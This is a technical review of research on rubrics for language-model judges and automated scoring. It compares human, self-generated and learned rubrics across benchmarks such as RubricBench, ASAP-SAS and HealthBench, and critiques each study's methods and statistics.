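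Suppose the shop compares 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies, of which 100 are as hard as those in RubricBench. Its judge is right on 90% of the ordinary pairs with or without a human rubric. On the hard pairs, a human rubric raises its accuracy from 52% to 85%. That 33-point gain raises overall accuracy by only about 3 points, from 86.2% to 89.5%. The human rubrics could still be worth their cost if the most harmful mistakes occur on the hard pairs.

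Generated rubrics can lower a judge's accuracy on easier pairs. On the same 12 tests, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself, and its accuracy fell on ten of them. The prompt told it to judge by those rubrics alone, so it could not use its general impression, which was usually right. This supports Chen and colleagues' warning that a poor rubric can be worse than none. Sun and colleagues did not test human rubrics on these benchmarks, so it is unknown whether those would have helped.

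The content of generated rubrics also falls short on other benchmarks. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares generated rubrics with the human ones in HealthBench and ResearchRubrics, and finds that models capture some of the general intent but not the detailed, clinically grounded criteria. Models wrote rubrics closer to the human ones when they were shown human rubrics for similar questions.

A human rubric can also contain part of the answer. If a criterion requires the response to admit that covering all cases is unrealistic, the judge doesn't have to work out that it is unrealistic. The gain from human rubrics therefore reflects the experts' knowledge of the task as well as their skill in choosing criteria. Researchers could separate the two by giving a judge the same facts in a plain note, without any criteria. Yamauchi and colleagues' results suggest that such knowledge can partly replace criteria,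 since removing the criteria hurt their judges' performance less when the judges had a reference answer.

The people who wrote the rubrics saw only the instructions, so they could not tailor a criterion to the preferred response. This safeguard works only if everyone who later reviews, edits or discards the rubrics knows equally little about the preferences. A reviewer who sends back a rubric because it selects the wrong response passes information about the label into the rubric, even if the reviewer writes none of it. The strictest design would fix the rubrics before anyone compares them with the preferences and keep them all, including those that disagree with the preferences.

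### Criteria that models define for themselves

Each rubric in RubricBench is specific to one instruction. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) instead had models define general criteria for a whole kind of task. Its framework, GER-Eval, gives a model a description of the task and asks for criteria, each with a name, definition and scale. The model then writes scoring instructions for each criterion and applies them. The paper tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 50 items from each of four datasets: HelpSteer2 (replies to instructions), USR (conversation), SummEval (news summaries) and SumPubMed (summaries of biomedical papers).

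The models wrote five to eight criteria per dataset, and GPT-4o checked which of them a human criterion covered. On average, the human criteria covered 88% of the models' criteria for HelpSteer2, 86% for USR, 68% for SumPubMed and 55% for SummEval. The methods tested on RubricBench reached only 24% to 46%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because it's far easier to guess that conversations should be coherent than to guess that one particular request is impossible, and because GPT-4o applied a looser standard for a match than RubricBench did.

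Siro and colleagues conclude that models apply their own criteria more reliably than human ones, but their figures don't support this. They had each model score the same items with and without worked examples, and correlated the two sets of scores. Across all models and datasets, the correlation averaged 0.71 with the models' own criteria and 0.76 with human criteria. The models' own criteria gave the higher correlation only on SummEval.

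The study also lacks the comparison that RubricBench provides. It reports correlations with people's scores only for judges using the human criteria. These ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 on USR, but from −0.09 to 0.30 on SumPubMed. We don't know whether the models would have matched people's scores more closely using their own criteria.

In a final test, all five models applied the criteria that GPT-4o and Llama had written. On USR, they agreed well on Llama's criteria, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 to 0.81, but their agreement on GPT-4o's criteria varied more, from 0.39 to 0.78. On SumPubMed, the models barely agreed, with an alpha of −0.11 to 0.18.

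Chen and colleagues cite this study as evidence against writing a rubric with one model and using it with others. But on USR, Llama's criteria worked well across all five models. On SumPubMed, the human criteria did little better than the generated ones, with an alpha of −0.11 to 0.26. The models' poor understanding of biomedical papers explains both results more simply than a mismatch between one model's criteria and another's.

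## Expert rubrics against learned rubrics in short-answer scoring

The models in RubricBench and GER-Eval wrote rubrics without seeing any human verdicts. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, used human scores to teach a model to write rubrics, then compared its rubrics with ones written by experts.

Wang and colleagues used ASAP-SAS, a collection of 17,043 short answers by American school students, released for a competition in 2012. The answers cover ten test questions, called items, five on science and five on reading. Each item has an expert rubric and a scale of 0 to 2 or 0 to 3. Ormerod and Kwako (2024) report in *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* that two people scored every answer. The competition also had a separate test set of 5,224 answers, but Wang and colleagues instead held back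 a fifth of the 17,043 for testing.

### How scoring errors change the instructions

The procedure learns a set of instructions for writing rubrics, which the paper calls an assessment skill. A skill consists of a fixed opening text and a list of rules that grows and changes during training. Each round has five steps:

1. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads the skill and the item and writes a rubric.
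2. The same model scores about 100 student answers with this rubric and gives a short reason for each score.
3. The system compares these scores with the human ones and counts each type of error, such as a 3 for an answer that people gave a 2.
4. A stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the errors, the reasons, the rubric and the skill. It groups the errors by likely cause and revises the skill.
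5. Qwen writes a new rubric from the revised skill and scores a separate validation set. The revised skill replaces the old one only if quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) rises on this set.

The next round uses a new batch of answers. Training stops after three rejected revisions in a row, or when the batches run out. Most runs took three to seven rounds.

The prompt forbids the stronger model from putting anything about the item's subject into the skill. For example, the model could add "explain how to score an answer that names a cause without explaining it", but not that an answer about osmosis must mention water. The human scores therefore affect the rubric only through general rules, and Qwen still has to supply the subject facts.

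The team tried three opening texts. The shortest is a one-sentence request for a rubric. The medium one adds an instruction to identify the key evidence and match it to score levels. The longest gives a five-step procedure in which the score depends mainly on how many key elements an answer contains.

### Results on the ten items

Qwen scored the test answers with no rubric, with rubrics from the unoptimised and learned skills, and with the expert rubric. The table shows the agreement (QWK) between Qwen's scores and the human scores. Ranges give the lowest and highest results among the three opening texts, except in the last row, where they give the lowest and highest of the three averages.

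| Item | Subject | No rubric | Unoptimised | Learned | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Science | 0.698 | 0.677 to 0.761 | 0.775 to 0.793 | 0.781 |
| 2 | Science | 0.431 | 0.477 to 0.574 | 0.519 to 0.733 | 0.642 |
| 3 | Reading | 0.397 | 0.260 to 0.392 | 0.448 to 0.473 | 0.317 |
| 4 | Reading | 0.433 | 0.348 to 0.525 | 0.404 to 0.598 | 0.405 |
| 5 | Science | 0.690 | 0.400 to 0.512 | 0.643 to 0.670 | 0.689 |
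| 6 | Science | 0.676 | 0.646 to 0.705 | 0.728 to 0.769 | 0.708 |
| 7 | Reading | 0.143 | 0.330 to 0.417 | 0.407 to 0.469 | 0.296 |
| 8 | Reading | 0.416 | 0.339 to 0.377 | 0.548 to 0.573 | 0.463 |
| 9 | Reading | 0.591 | 0.111 to 0.292 | 0.567 to 0.656 | 0.563 |
| 10 | Science | 0.427 | 0.260 to 0.315 | 0.483 to 0.648 | 0.620 |
| Average | | 0.49 | 0.42 to 0.45 | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.55 |

Learning raised QWK in 27 of the 30 combinations of item and opening text. It left one unchanged and lowered two, both on item 4. After learning, average QWK was highest with the one-sentence opening (0.62) and lowest with the five-step procedure (0.57).

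The unoptimised rubrics did worse on average than no rubric, which is consistent with how poorly generated rubrics performed on RubricBench. Mismatched scales may partly explain this. The published prompt for writing rubrics includes the skill and the item but not the score range. Unless the item's text gave the range, Qwen could have written a five-level rubric for an item that people scored from 0 to 2. In that case, some of the improvement from learning may have come from correcting the scale.

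The expert rubrics raised average QWK by about 0.06 over no rubric, with the largest gains on items 2 and 10. They scored below no rubric on four items, by 0.08 on item 3, 0.028 on both items 4 and 9, and 0.001 on item 5. Each test set had between about 260 and 360 answers, so differences of 0.03 could easily be noise. For example, the expert rubric for item 9 scored 0.563 in the main test but averaged 0.526 over three different splits of the data, with the same text each time. Only item 3 is a reasonably clear case of an expert rubric lowering the score.

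### Phrases for people and rules for models

Wang and colleagues believe the learned rubrics did better because they suit a language model. Experts wrote the original rubrics for human raters, with phrases like "a thoughtful and thorough examination of the text". The learned rubrics list the elements an answer needs and define the boundaries between scores.

*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exams, contains rubrics in two styles. One gives the top level to students who apply the right acceleration "consistently" and the next level to those who do so "sometimes". Another is a checklist that gives points for particular steps in each part of the problem, such as using the right equation.

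Suppose a science test has this item, scored from 0 to 2: "A metal spoon and a wooden spoon have been in the same drawer all day. Why does the metal one feel colder?" A rubric for human raters might award 2 for a clear understanding of heat transfer, 1 for a partial understanding and 0 for little or none. A rubric in the learned style might read:

- Element A: the two spoons have the same temperature.
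- Element B: metal conducts heat better, or takes heat from the hand faster.
- Score 2 for both elements, 1 for either one and 0 for neither.
- "Metal is a cold material" does not count as either element.

| Student's answer | Teacher's score | Qualitative rubric | Explicit rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They're both at room temperature but metal pulls the heat out of your hand quicker." | 2 | 2 | 2 |
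| "Metal conducts heat better than wood." | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| "Metal is a cold material." | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| "The spoon isn't cold, it only feels that way." | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Judges could reasonably differ on the two middle answers under the qualitative rubric, but the explicit rubric makes their scores clear. The last student gets no credit under the explicit rubric because the answer states neither element, although the teacher gives credit for noticing something true and relevant.

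The explanation fits the difference between subjects. Averaged over the three opening texts, the learned rubrics beat the expert ones by about 0.10 on the reading items and did no better on the science items. Judging how well a student has understood a text is harder to put into words than checking for a fact. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results on these ten items and found that language models generally agree with people less on the reading items, so the expert rubrics also had more room for improvement there. The scoring prompt may also have contributed. With every kind of rubric, it introduced the model as a grader of "science open-ended items" even when the item was about reading, but only the learned rubrics could adapt to this.

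Not all the expert rubrics are vague, though. Ormerod and Kwako describe them as focused on specific pieces of information. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rubric for item 5 counts key elements and awards 3 points for four, 2 for three and 1 for one or two. The learned rubrics did slightly worse than the expert one on that item, as one would expect if their advantage comes from being explicit.

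Item 7 is harder to explain this way. Students must name one character trait of a girl called Rose and give one detail from the story that supports it. The expert rubric awards a point for each, but nothing for the detail unless the trait is acceptable. Its elements are explicit, yet Qwen reached a QWK of only 0.296 with it. Hardy found that models often accepted "frustrated" or "helping" as traits, although these describe a passing emotion or an action. The rubric does not define a trait, so a boundary rule might help, and the learned rubrics did reach 0.41 to 0.47. But when Hardy gave models more detailed instructions on this point, their scoring barely improved. The trial was informal, but it suggests that some of the problem comes from the model's understanding rather than the rubric.

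The form of a learned rubric depends on the human judgments it has to match, so learning does not always produce a list of elements. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of AI-written research papers, used a similar loop to improve a prompt for writing rubrics, so that the rubrics would score experts' writing above a model's. The initial rubrics were long checklists of a paper's content and favoured the model's writing by 7.6 to 3.4. The learned rubrics rewarded economy and careful selection, and favoured the experts' writing by 5.0 to 2.7.

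### An uneven comparison

The learned rubrics had an advantage over the expert ones because each skill was learned from human scores on the same item used to test it. The test answers were new, but the raters' habits and the score boundaries were the same. With batches of about 100 and validation sets of roughly 200 to 270, a typical run used between 500 and 1,000 human scores, more than a teacher usually has for a new question.

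These scores also reflect some of the experts' work. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the raters used a rubric to score the answers. The loop is never given the expert rubric, but it learns from the scores of people who had probably applied it. The results are good evidence that human scores can help convey the raters' standard to this small model, but much weaker evidence that a developer can do without experts.

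Nobody adjusted the expert rubrics for Qwen. A fairer test would put each expert rubric through the same loop, so that both kinds could be revised using the same errors. To test the effect of wording alone, a model could rewrite the expert rubrics as explicit elements and boundaries without seeing any scores. If the rewritten rubrics did as well as the learned ones, the wording would explain the gain. A larger judge might also apply phrases written for people more accurately, which would narrow the gap between expert and learned rubrics.

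Another study suggests that the benefit of such a loop depends on the judge. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) revised the rubric itself instead of the instructions for writing one. Starting from one sentence that asked for a score from 1 to 6, the procedure could produce a rubric that beat one carefully written by humans. But revision helped four of the five models on one set of essays and only two on another.

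### The effect of choosing the best variant

The paper reports that a learned skill had the highest QWK on nine of the ten items. That count uses whichever of the three opening texts scored best on each item's test results, while the expert rubric has only one result per item. With a single opening text fixed in advance, the learned skill would have beaten both the expert rubric and no rubric on seven items with the one-sentence opening, seven with the medium one, and five with the longest.

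Choosing the best learned result afterwards also inflates the advantage. The best of the three learned results averages 0.64 over the ten items, 0.09 above the expert rubrics. The mean of all three is 0.60, only 0.05 above them. The team could have avoided the problem by using the validation data to choose the opening text.

Seven of the ten items have results for only one random split of the data. For items 1, 7 and 9, the team repeated the experiment on three splits.

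| Item | Learned, average of three splits | Expert, average of three splits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.779 to 0.787 | 0.792 |
| 7 | 0.430 to 0.457 | 0.303 |
| 9 | 0.578 to 0.606 | 0.526 |

The advantage on items 7 and 9 persisted. On item 1, the best learned skill had been slightly ahead in the main test, but the expert rubric was slightly ahead of all three learned skills on average. The revisions also vary between runs. When the team ran the longest opening three times on the same split of item 1, learning raised QWK from 0.742 to 0.775 twice and lowered it to 0.728 once.

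### Other ways to use the same scores

A developer with hundreds of human scores could train a judge instead. Kim and colleagues did this on the same ten items. They also tested AnalyticScore, in which a model lists statements that students make, usually 15 per item, and marks how fully each answer contains each statement. A formula fitted to the human scores then turns these marks into a score, much as Rulers does with its checklist.

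| Scorer | How it used human scores | Average QWK |
|---|---|---|
| A second human rater | Not applicable | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with the expert rubric | Training | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without a rubric | Training | 0.76 |
| AnalyticScore with GPT-4.1-mini | Fitting the formula | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 with the expert rubric | Ten examples for each score | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with learned rubrics | Revising the skill | 0.57 to 0.62 |
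| Qwen3.5-9B with the expert rubric | None | 0.55 |

The figures for Qwen come from different test answers, so small differences between them and the others mean little. But the gap between the learned rubrics and the trained judges is large. After the Llama model had trained on the scores, the expert rubric added only about 0.02. The trained judge had apparently learned most of the standard without the rubric, but a teacher could not read or correct what it had learned.

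AnalyticScore shows that explicit elements can work better than they did in the learned rubrics. On item 7 it reached 0.61, compared with 0.47 for the best learned rubric. Fitting each element's weight to human scores may have helped, since Qwen had to choose the score boundaries from general rules. However, AnalyticScore also used a different model and found its elements in real student answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the weights.

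### When stricter elements reject good answers

Item 4 asks for a critical stance on a text, and its raters judged the quality of the answer as a whole. With the medium opening text, learning lowered QWK on this item from 0.525 to 0.480. The errors also changed direction:

| Error | Before learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| People gave 0, the model gave 1 | 51 | 9 |
| People gave 1, the model gave 0 | 11 | 82 |

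The skill stopped the model from scoring too generously but made it far too strict. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the opening text, which directs the model to look for key evidence. Each revision defined the elements more narrowly, until the rubric excluded answers that people had credited for partial understanding, like the last answer about the spoons. With the one-sentence opening, which didn't mention elements, QWK rose from 0.348 to 0.598.

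This explanation is plausible for item 4 but doesn't fit every reading item. On item 9, the medium and longest openings also encouraged the model to look for elements, yet learning raised QWK from 0.146 to 0.656 and from 0.111 to 0.575, respectively. An item's scoring standard probably matters more than its subject.

The validation check did not prevent the damage. It accepts a revision if overall QWK rises on a few hundred answers, so a revision can pass by luck, especially when several candidates are tested on the same answers. Overall QWK can also rise despite new errors if the revision corrects enough old ones.

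Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RubricWorld*, check for this problem by measuring, at each boundary between neighbouring scores, what share of the wrong decisions an edit corrects and what share of the right decisions it spoils. For example, an edit that corrects 6 of 20 wrong decisions and spoils 2 of 80 right ones has rates of 30% and 2.5%. Their system accepts an edit only if fresh answers show, with statistical confidence, that it corrects at least 80% of the errors it targets and spoils no more than 8% of the right decisions at each boundary they chose to protect. On item 4, a check at the boundary between 0 and 1 would have counted the newly rejected answers separately from the corrected ones.

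The idea is useful, but the reported gains are hard to trust. With the original rubric, GPT-5-mini had a QWK of 0.05 on one of the ASAP-SAS items, far below any result for Qwen. A score that low suggests a fault in the set-up, and an edited rubric might correct that fault without describing good answers any better.

### Using the learned rules on other items

Because the rules contain no subject matter, a skill learned on one item can be used to write a rubric for another. Wang and colleagues applied each learned skill to the nine other items without further training, which gives 90 transfers for each opening text. Depending on the opening, 62% to 76% of transfers beat the target item's unoptimised skill, with a median gain of 11% to 18%. Some rules, such as those on how to handle vague phrasing or when to merge overlapping elements, therefore seem useful beyond the item they were learned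 on.

But the unoptimised skills are a weak baseline. Their average QWK was 0.42 to 0.45, so a gain of 11% to 18% would bring it to between 0.46 and 0.54. This is a rough estimate, since it applies median gains to averages, but it is close to the 0.49 that Qwen reached with no rubric and below the 0.55 it reached with the expert rubrics. The paper does not compare transferred skills against using no rubric, which is the comparison that matters most to a teacher with a new question and no scored answers.

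Transferred skills rarely did as well as skills learned on the target item, matching or beating them in 3% of transfers with the one-sentence opening, 16% with the medium one and 27% with the longest. The team concludes that a detailed opening text makes the learned rules transfer better because it leaves them less room to adapt to one item. Part of the trend may arise because transferred skills had less improvement to match with the longest opening, where learning on the target item brought no gain on item 2 and a small loss on item 4.

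A rule can also be too specific to one item without mentioning that item's subject matter. "Give the top score only if the answer contains two separate pieces of evidence" could apply to any school subject. It would suit item 7, which awards one point for a trait and one for a detail, but would be far too lenient for item 5, where the top score requires four elements. Wang and colleagues suggest learning rules from many items at once and keeping only those that the items share. This could remove rules that only describe one item's scale, but they have not yet tested it.

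## Rubrics learned from preferences, comments and earlier rubrics

Wang and colleagues used several hundred human scores for each test question, more than most developers have. Preference pairs are much easier to find, and public datasets contain tens of thousands of them. But a pair records only which response a person preferred, not why. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues published Support Vector Rubrics (SVR), a method for inferring the reasons from many pairs and writing them as criteria.

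### From preference pairs to criteria

The training data came from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences about replies to general, coding, scientific and multilingual requests. After removing pairs that overlapped with their test benchmarks, Sun and colleagues had 36,591 left. They ran three rounds of the following procedure:

1. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, receives a prompt with the preferred and the rejected response. It proposes 2 to 6 criteria that the preferred response satisfies better. A program merges the criteria from all pairs into one bank and removes near-duplicates.
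2. The same model judges both responses on each criterion. It passes or fails each response and also names the better one. The criterion scores 1 if only the preferred response passes, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. Being named as better adds 0.25 for the preferred response and subtracts 0.25 for the rejected one.
3. Training fits a general weight for each criterion and a small network, the selector, which estimates from the words of the prompt how relevant each criterion is.
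4. A program deletes criteria that contribute little.
5. Pairs that the system still gets wrong, or gets right only narrowly, go back to the first step. For each of them, GPT-OSS-120B also writes a plausible response that is worse than the preferred one, so that the new criteria have to catch subtler faults.

The criterion scores combine into a margin, which is positive when the system agrees with the human preference:

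margin = sum of (relevance to the prompt × general weight × criterion score)

Suppose the shop's manager prefers a reply that states the deadline to a warmer reply that leaves it out. The criterion "States any time limit" scores 1.25. Both replies pass "Has a warm tone", but the rejected one is warmer, so this criterion scores −0.25. If relevance times weight is 0.6 for the time limit and 0.4 for the tone, the margin is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. If those products are instead 0.1 and 0.9, the margin is about −0.10 and the system wrongly picks the warmer reply. Training would then give the time limit more influence on prompts about returns.

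The method is named after support vector machines, classifiers whose dividing line depends on the examples closest to it. The pairs in the last step play a similar role to those examples.

At test time, the system picks six criteria from the bank of about 1,000 using only the prompt. A judge then applies them to both responses in one call. A model may also reword the chosen criteria to suit the prompt. This rewording could add task-specific requirements, but the ablations don't measure how much it contributes.

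### How close SVR comes to human rubrics

The table shows accuracy on RubricBench, whose hard pairs each come with a human rubric.

| Source of the standard | Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human rubrics | GPT-OSS-120B | 83.1% |
| SVR | GPT-OSS-120B | 82.8% |
| No rubric | GPT-5.4 | 61.1% |
| Preferences, without written criteria | Skywork, a trained reward model | 61.0% |
| Rubrics the judge wrote | GPT-5.4 | 60.3% |
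| Rubrics the judge wrote | GPT-OSS-120B | 59.0% |
| RRD, which splits broad criteria into finer ones | GPT-OSS-120B | 57.6% |
| No rubric | GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% |
| Rubric-ARM, a trained rubric generator | GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% |

SVR reduces the gap between self-written and human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3. With 1,147 pairs, the 0.3 figure is uncertain by about three points either way. The judge's weights never change, so the improvement must come from the criteria and how SVR selects and combines them. The same bank also worked with four other judges, which scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

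SVR and the judge using human rubrics made mostly different errors, so SVR did not simply rediscover the experts' criteria. Only SVR was right on 152 pairs, only the judge with human rubrics was right on 155, and both were wrong on 42. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 33.

The ablations suggest that choosing the decisive criterion matters most. Accuracy was 81.5% with only the top criterion from the bank and fell to 64.3% with six equally weighted criteria, presumably because the less relevant ones outweighed the decisive one. When Sun and colleagues replaced the request for distinguishing criteria with the usual question of what makes a good response, accuracy was 73.5%, still far above the 59.0% for self-written rubrics.

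Much of the learned standard is therefore in the selector and the weights, which together have up to 1.5 million parameters. A developer can read and edit the criterion that decided a case, but can't easily see why the selector chose it. In this respect SVR lies between a learned rubric and a trained judge.

It is also unclear what the chosen criteria measure. The researchers argue that the selector matches criteria to topics, so a word like "python" leads it to choose criteria about code. But on RubricBench, it chose the bank's 159 code criteria a total of 32 times, its 27 science and mathematics criteria twice, and its 33 safety criteria 14,603 times. SVR was still right on 83% of code pairs and 82% of science and mathematics pairs. General criteria may decide most of these pairs, or the topic labels may describe the criteria badly. The counts also come to about 40 selections per pair,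 although the judge uses six criteria.

### What the preference pairs did not teach

Of the 159 code criteria, 118 concern format, such as whether the code is in a marked block. The bank also lacks a criterion for whether a response did what the user asked. One user asked for a self-introduction to be polished, and SVR ranked a neat list of suggestions above the revised text, which the human rubric required.

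SVR trailed human rubrics most on safety, where it scored 83.8% and they scored 92.5%. HelpSteer3 contains few refusals, so SVR had little to learn from. SVR was also less accurate on safety than the same judge without a rubric, scoring 82.8% against 91.4% on RewardBench and 72.4% against 83.3% on RewardBench 2. But it raised the judge's accuracy on precise instructions from 67.5% to 81.9%. Over all 12 tests from these two benchmarks and RM-Bench, the judge averaged 87.2% with SVR and 87.0% without a rubric.

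### A judge that can reject its rubric

SVR's judge must apply any criteria it receives, including poor ones. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured the harm a poor rubric can do and trained a judge to reject such rubrics. Two 8-billion-parameter models wrote several rubrics for each of a set of difficult pairs from RM-Bench, and GPT-5 rated the rubrics from 1 to 5. The comparison used 300 pairs with at least one rubric rated 4 or 5 and at least one rated 1 or 2.

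| Judge trained from | No rubric | Random rubric | High-rated rubric | Low-rated rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

Low-rated rubrics made both judges more than 10 points less accurate than they were with no rubric. This is good evidence that a judge will follow a misleading rubric even when it would have done better without one. The result is weaker evidence that anyone could identify such rubrics in advance, because GPT-5 rated them partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one. A rubric that favored the rejected response would therefore have received a low rating.

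C2 learns from the same kind of effect without using GPT-5's ratings. The model writes 16 rubrics for each training pair, and the system measures how each one changes the judge's probability of choosing the preferred response. Suppose this probability is 60% without a rubric. A rubric that raises it to 80% is helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge would still choose correctly.

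The system keeps the most helpful rubric and the most misleading one for each pair of responses. It trains a generator to prefer the helpful rubric. It also trains a judge to choose the right response and to recognise whether a rubric is helpful or misleading. If the judge classifies a rubric as misleading at test time, it assesses the pair again without a rubric. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, so the rubrics reflect human judgments only indirectly. The generator receives both the prompt and the two responses, whereas SVR fixes its criteria before it receives the responses.

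C2's ablations separate the effect of the learned rubrics from that of the new judge. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The ordinary judge was trained on the same preferences but without rubrics.

| Rubrics | Judge | Tulu3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 61.4% | 79.6% |
| Self-written | Ordinary | 58.6% | 80.5% |
| Learned | Ordinary | 62.7% | 81.2% |
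| Learned | Able to reject | 64.5% | 83.5% |

Learned rubrics beat self-written ones with both models, but with the ordinary judge they were only 1.3 to 1.6 points better than no rubric. The judge that could reject rubrics added about two more points. It helped most when most rubrics were bad. As the share of low-rated rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the ordinary Qwen judge fell from 73% to 52%, while the one that could reject rubrics fell only from 76% to 70%.

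Kawabata and Sugawara used rubrics from Qwen3-32B, a larger model, as their upper reference point and did not test hand-written ones. Averaged over four benchmarks, C2 matched the larger model's rubrics with the Qwen judge (78.5% against 78.4%) but was far behind with the Tulu judge (58.3% against 70.4%).

### Borrowing rubrics from similar questions

A developer who already has expert rubrics for some questions can use them as examples when generating rubrics for new questions. *RubricRAG* does this with HealthBench. For each new question, it finds the 20 most similar questions in a training set and puts them, with their physician-written rubrics, into the prompt of Qwen3-14B, which generates the new rubric.

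To test the rubrics, a smaller model scored one physician-written response to each of 300 questions, once with the physicians' rubric and once with a generated one. The table compares the two sets of scores.

| Generator | Spearman correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.331 | 0.134 |
| No examples (zero-shot) | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| Fine-tuned on physicians' rubrics | 0.457 | 0.287 |
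| Random examples (few-shot) | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Similar examples, with prior reasoning | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| Similar examples, without prior reasoning | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Physicians' own rubrics | 1 | 0.366 |

Retrieval did best, but the similarity of the examples may account for only part of the gain. With reasoning before writing, the few-shot generator reached 0.466 and retrieval reached 0.495, a difference that could easily be noise with 300 questions. Turning off the reasoning brought a larger rise, from 0.495 to 0.545. Fine-tuning produced rubrics with more of the physicians' wording than few-shot prompting did, but it didn't bring the scores any closer to the physicians' scores.

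The negative average for zero-shot rubrics probably arises because the generator attaches negative points to good behaviour. In the published example, about a woman in labour at a rural health post, it gave −5 for "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications". Five of the ten criteria are written this way, and a response that met all ten would score 0. In the published rubric written with retrieved examples, only one criterion has this fault. The examples may therefore help partly by showing the generator how to write a penalty, which a developer could also explain in a sentence.

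Because each question has only one response, the correlation also can't show whether two rubrics rank different answers to the same question alike, which a developer choosing between such answers needs to know. It shows only whether the rubrics give high scores to the same questions' responses.

*RubricRAG* also compares physicians' rubrics at different levels of detail. It tests whether several judges from the Qwen family prefer a physician's response to a deliberately bad one. They did so most reliably with criteria written for each question, less reliably with the 37 criteria that HealthBench shares across many questions, and least reliably with no rubric. Coarse criteria caused many ties because both responses satisfied them.

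However, the design favors specific criteria. The bad responses came from a model that answered each question while following rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. A bad response might therefore be clear and well organized but cover the wrong things, a fault that a question-specific rubric is especially good at detecting.

### Learning from comments

Experts also reveal their standards when they comment on drafts. Unlike a preference pair, a comment such as "give the date, not just 'soon'" shows where the fault is and why it matters. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) learns a rubric from such comments.

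A model first drafts a rubric from a set of comments. It then receives the passages that experts commented on, predicts each comment using the rubric, and names the criteria it used. An evaluator compares each prediction with the real comment. The model uses the mismatches to revise the relevant criteria, for example by splitting one that is too broad. After ten rounds, the rubric that predicts best on separate validation drafts goes on to the final test.

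For reviews of research proposals, the initial rubric had five criteria, for problems such as missing citations and vague methods. The refined rubric had nine, and one of the new criteria covered literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

The evaluator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored predicted comments from 0 to 10. The table gives the average over nine tasks and the results for the two tasks with naturally occurring comments.

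| Information given to the model | All nine tasks | Research proposals | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 2.90 | 3.00 | 7.98 |
| Three similar past comments | 3.97 | 3.05 | 8.39 |
| Initial rubric | 4.66 | 3.21 | 8.54 |
| Refined rubric | 4.93 | 3.42 | 8.71 |

Most of the average gain comes from the other seven tasks, for which a model wrote the comments from existing rubrics. On the cybersecurity task, for example, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. These tasks show that the method can recover a rubric from comments that were based on one. The natural comments better test whether it can find an unwritten standard, but the gains on them were much smaller. All the proposal comments came from one reviewer, so the rubric learned from them may describe one person's habits.

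Six of the artificial tasks have expert checklists to compare with the learned rubrics. On a 10-point scale, refinement raised the rubrics' coverage of the checklists by 1.17 points on average and lowered their precision by 0.19. Yoshida and colleagues did not give the checklists to the model that predicted comments, so it is unknown how close the learned rubrics came to the best possible score.

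### Quality or authorship?

Another way to get preferences is to assume that one kind of author writes better than another. *Aligning Autoresearch*, published in October 2026, treats expert prose as better than a model's. The researchers removed one section at a time from 13 published papers and had a model write a replacement. They used eight papers to optimise the prompt for writing rubrics and held back five. The reversal described earlier, in which human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7, occurred on those five.

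These scores could rise and fall in the same way if the rubric had learned to recognise a model's style, because the procedure rewards anything that separates the two authors. The optimiser is instructed to look for "genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but a model can't always distinguish them. Testing on held-out papers doesn't rule this out, because a stylistic habit will appear in new papers too.

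A better test would compare texts by the same kind of author and include pairs in which the model wrote the better text. Readers who don't know who wrote each text would first decide which one in each pair is better.

| Held-out pair | A rubric that captures quality chooses | A rubric that identifies the author chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Good and poor human text | The good one | Either one, about equally often |
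| Good and poor model text | The good one | Either one, about equally often |
| Good model text and poor human text | The model's | The human's |

The study ran part of this test. With the learned rubrics, human papers scored above GPT-5.6's versions by 1.39 points when their writing quality was high, 0.95 when it was medium and 0.37 when it was low. Rubrics that only detected the author would have produced similar gaps for all three groups, so these seem to capture some quality. Even the poorly written human papers scored higher than GPT-5.6's versions, which may be correct or may show a remaining bias towards human authors. Blind readers would have to compare the same texts to settle this.

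The researchers also trained a model on the rubrics. In a blind comparison of sections from their own papers, they preferred the trained model's version to the original model's in 16 of 18 cases. The comparison was small, but it suggests that the rubrics reward qualities readers value. After the first round of training, which used a single set of rubrics, the model scored 11.0 on that set, where human writing scores 10, but its score on a later set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets brought that score back to 10.4.

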